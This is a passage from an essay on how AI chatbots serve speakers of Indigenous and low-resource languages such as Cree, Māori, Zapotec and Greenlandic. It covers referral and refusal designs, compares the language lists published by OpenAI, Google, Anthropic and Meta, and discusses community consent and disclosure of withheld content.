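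**Referring people to speakers.** A refusal is more useful if it tells the user where to get help. Anthropic wants Claude always to be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and to give emergency contacts or basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. For language questions, the system could name a language centre that has agreed to take them and that replies, since a referral that never gets an answer is no more useful than a refusal. The company that runs the system should pay the centre for its time. The system should not send people to individual elders, because a popular chatbot could refer 200 learners a week to Ayapaneco's few speakers.

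**Refusing bulk teaching material.** A system could answer questions about single words but refuse to write whole vocabulary books, courses or flashcard sets in languages where it hasn't passed a test. This would block the requests that spread errors furthest without affecting a speaker with a private question. It would also block a Cree teacher who wanted a rough draft to correct, but the teacher could use a community tool or give the model a checked word list to arrange, so that it wouldn't have to supply any Cree itself. A dishonest publisher could get around the rule by asking for ten words at a time. Applying the 90% threshold to every word would limit the damage if the model's confidence were reliable.

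For the parent in Nuuk, the system could combine several of these. It could repeat the question in Danish and show a fixed Greenlandic sentence telling the parent to call the nurse, along with the nurse's phone number, so that a parent who doesn't read Danish would at least learn whom to call. It would give the dose only if it had interpreted the question correctly and could take the figure from a reliable medical source.

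### What the companies publish

AI companies' published language lists cover different things. OpenAI's *How to change your language setting in ChatGPT* lists 59 languages for the program's menus and buttons. Google lists more than 100 languages that all its Gemini models can understand and that its text-producing Gemini models can reply in. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives test scores for English and 14 other languages.

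| Language | ChatGPT's language setting | Gemini's supported languages | Claude's published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiswahili | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yorùbá | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hausa | No | Yes | No |
| Māori | No | Yes | No |
| Quechua | No | No | No |
| Greenlandic | No | No | No |

A chatbot may still answer in a language that its developer doesn't list as supported. OpenAI tells developers that its models are "optimized for English" but usually reply in the language of the prompt. Anthropic's *How to use Claude in your preferred language* lists eleven language settings for the menus, but says people can chat "in any language" and Claude will reply in the one they use. OpenAI has a clearer fallback for its own customer service, promising in *How can I contact support?* to continue in the customer's language if it supports that language, and otherwise in English.

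Replying in the user's language can conflict with admitting uncertainty. Anthropic wants Claude to reply in the user's language by default, though businesses that build on Claude can change this, and to acknowledge when it lacks knowledge. If Claude can't write Zapotec, it can't reliably admit this in Zapotec, so it would have to break the default to be honest. In Anthropic's example of a business that has asked for replies in formal English and a customer who writes in French, Claude might answer in both languages if it can't tell what the business intended. Claude could similarly give a short stored sentence in Zapotec, followed by an explanation in Spanish.

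Claude scores high in the languages for which Anthropic reports results. On a general-knowledge test, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5% of its English score in Yorùbá, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 reaches 87%. Both figures come from the models' highest effort setting, so a service that uses a lower setting to save money may get worse results. Anthropic also says Claude keeps "meaningful capabilities" in languages with fewer digital resources and advises developers to test the languages they need. It gives no figure for Cree, Māori or Quechua, so a developer can't tell what "meaningful" means for those languages. The First Peoples' Cultural Council, the Endangered Languages Project and Pine warn that companies may demonstrate a tool in English without explaining that, to their knowledge, almost no AI technology can match that quality in any Indigenous language.

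Google's list includes Māori, Hawaiian and Samoan but gives no information on how well Gemini writes them or whether anyone from those communities agreed. It doesn't show whether Google asked Māori people the question that Peter-Lucas Jones raised about Siri. There is also nothing about consent on Anthropic's two language pages or OpenAI's two. The companies may have asked for it, but a Māori speaker can't find out from these pages.

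OpenAI's plans for adapting its models to different places are built around countries. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes what governments have asked for and a version of ChatGPT for students that OpenAI is piloting in Estonia. OpenAI promises local languages and accents, but the post does not mention Indigenous peoples or the consent of language communities. A country-based approach would suit Estonian better than South Sámi, whose speakers live in two countries, or Mixtec, whose speakers have reason to doubt that their government speaks for them.

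In the same post, OpenAI promises to tell users when the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, including what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. This practice would also be useful for restricted knowledge. A chatbot that withholds a winter story could explain that the story's owners tell it only at certain times. But OpenAI's promise covers only legal requirements, and a community's own rules seldom have the force of law.

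Meta gives less detail about the languages in the training data for its Muse Spark model. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta tells users they can "swap languages" during a voice conversation. Its summary of the training data (Meta, 2026) describes the languages as "Multiple languages and geographies, including EU official languages". A Zapotec speaker can't tell from that description whether the data includes any Zapotec.

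A more useful list would show, for each language, whether the model can read it, whether it can write it, which speakers tested it and who agreed to its release. A developer choosing a model for a clinic in Nuuk would see from a blank entry that nobody had tested its Greenlandic, and could put the nurse's number at the top of the screen.
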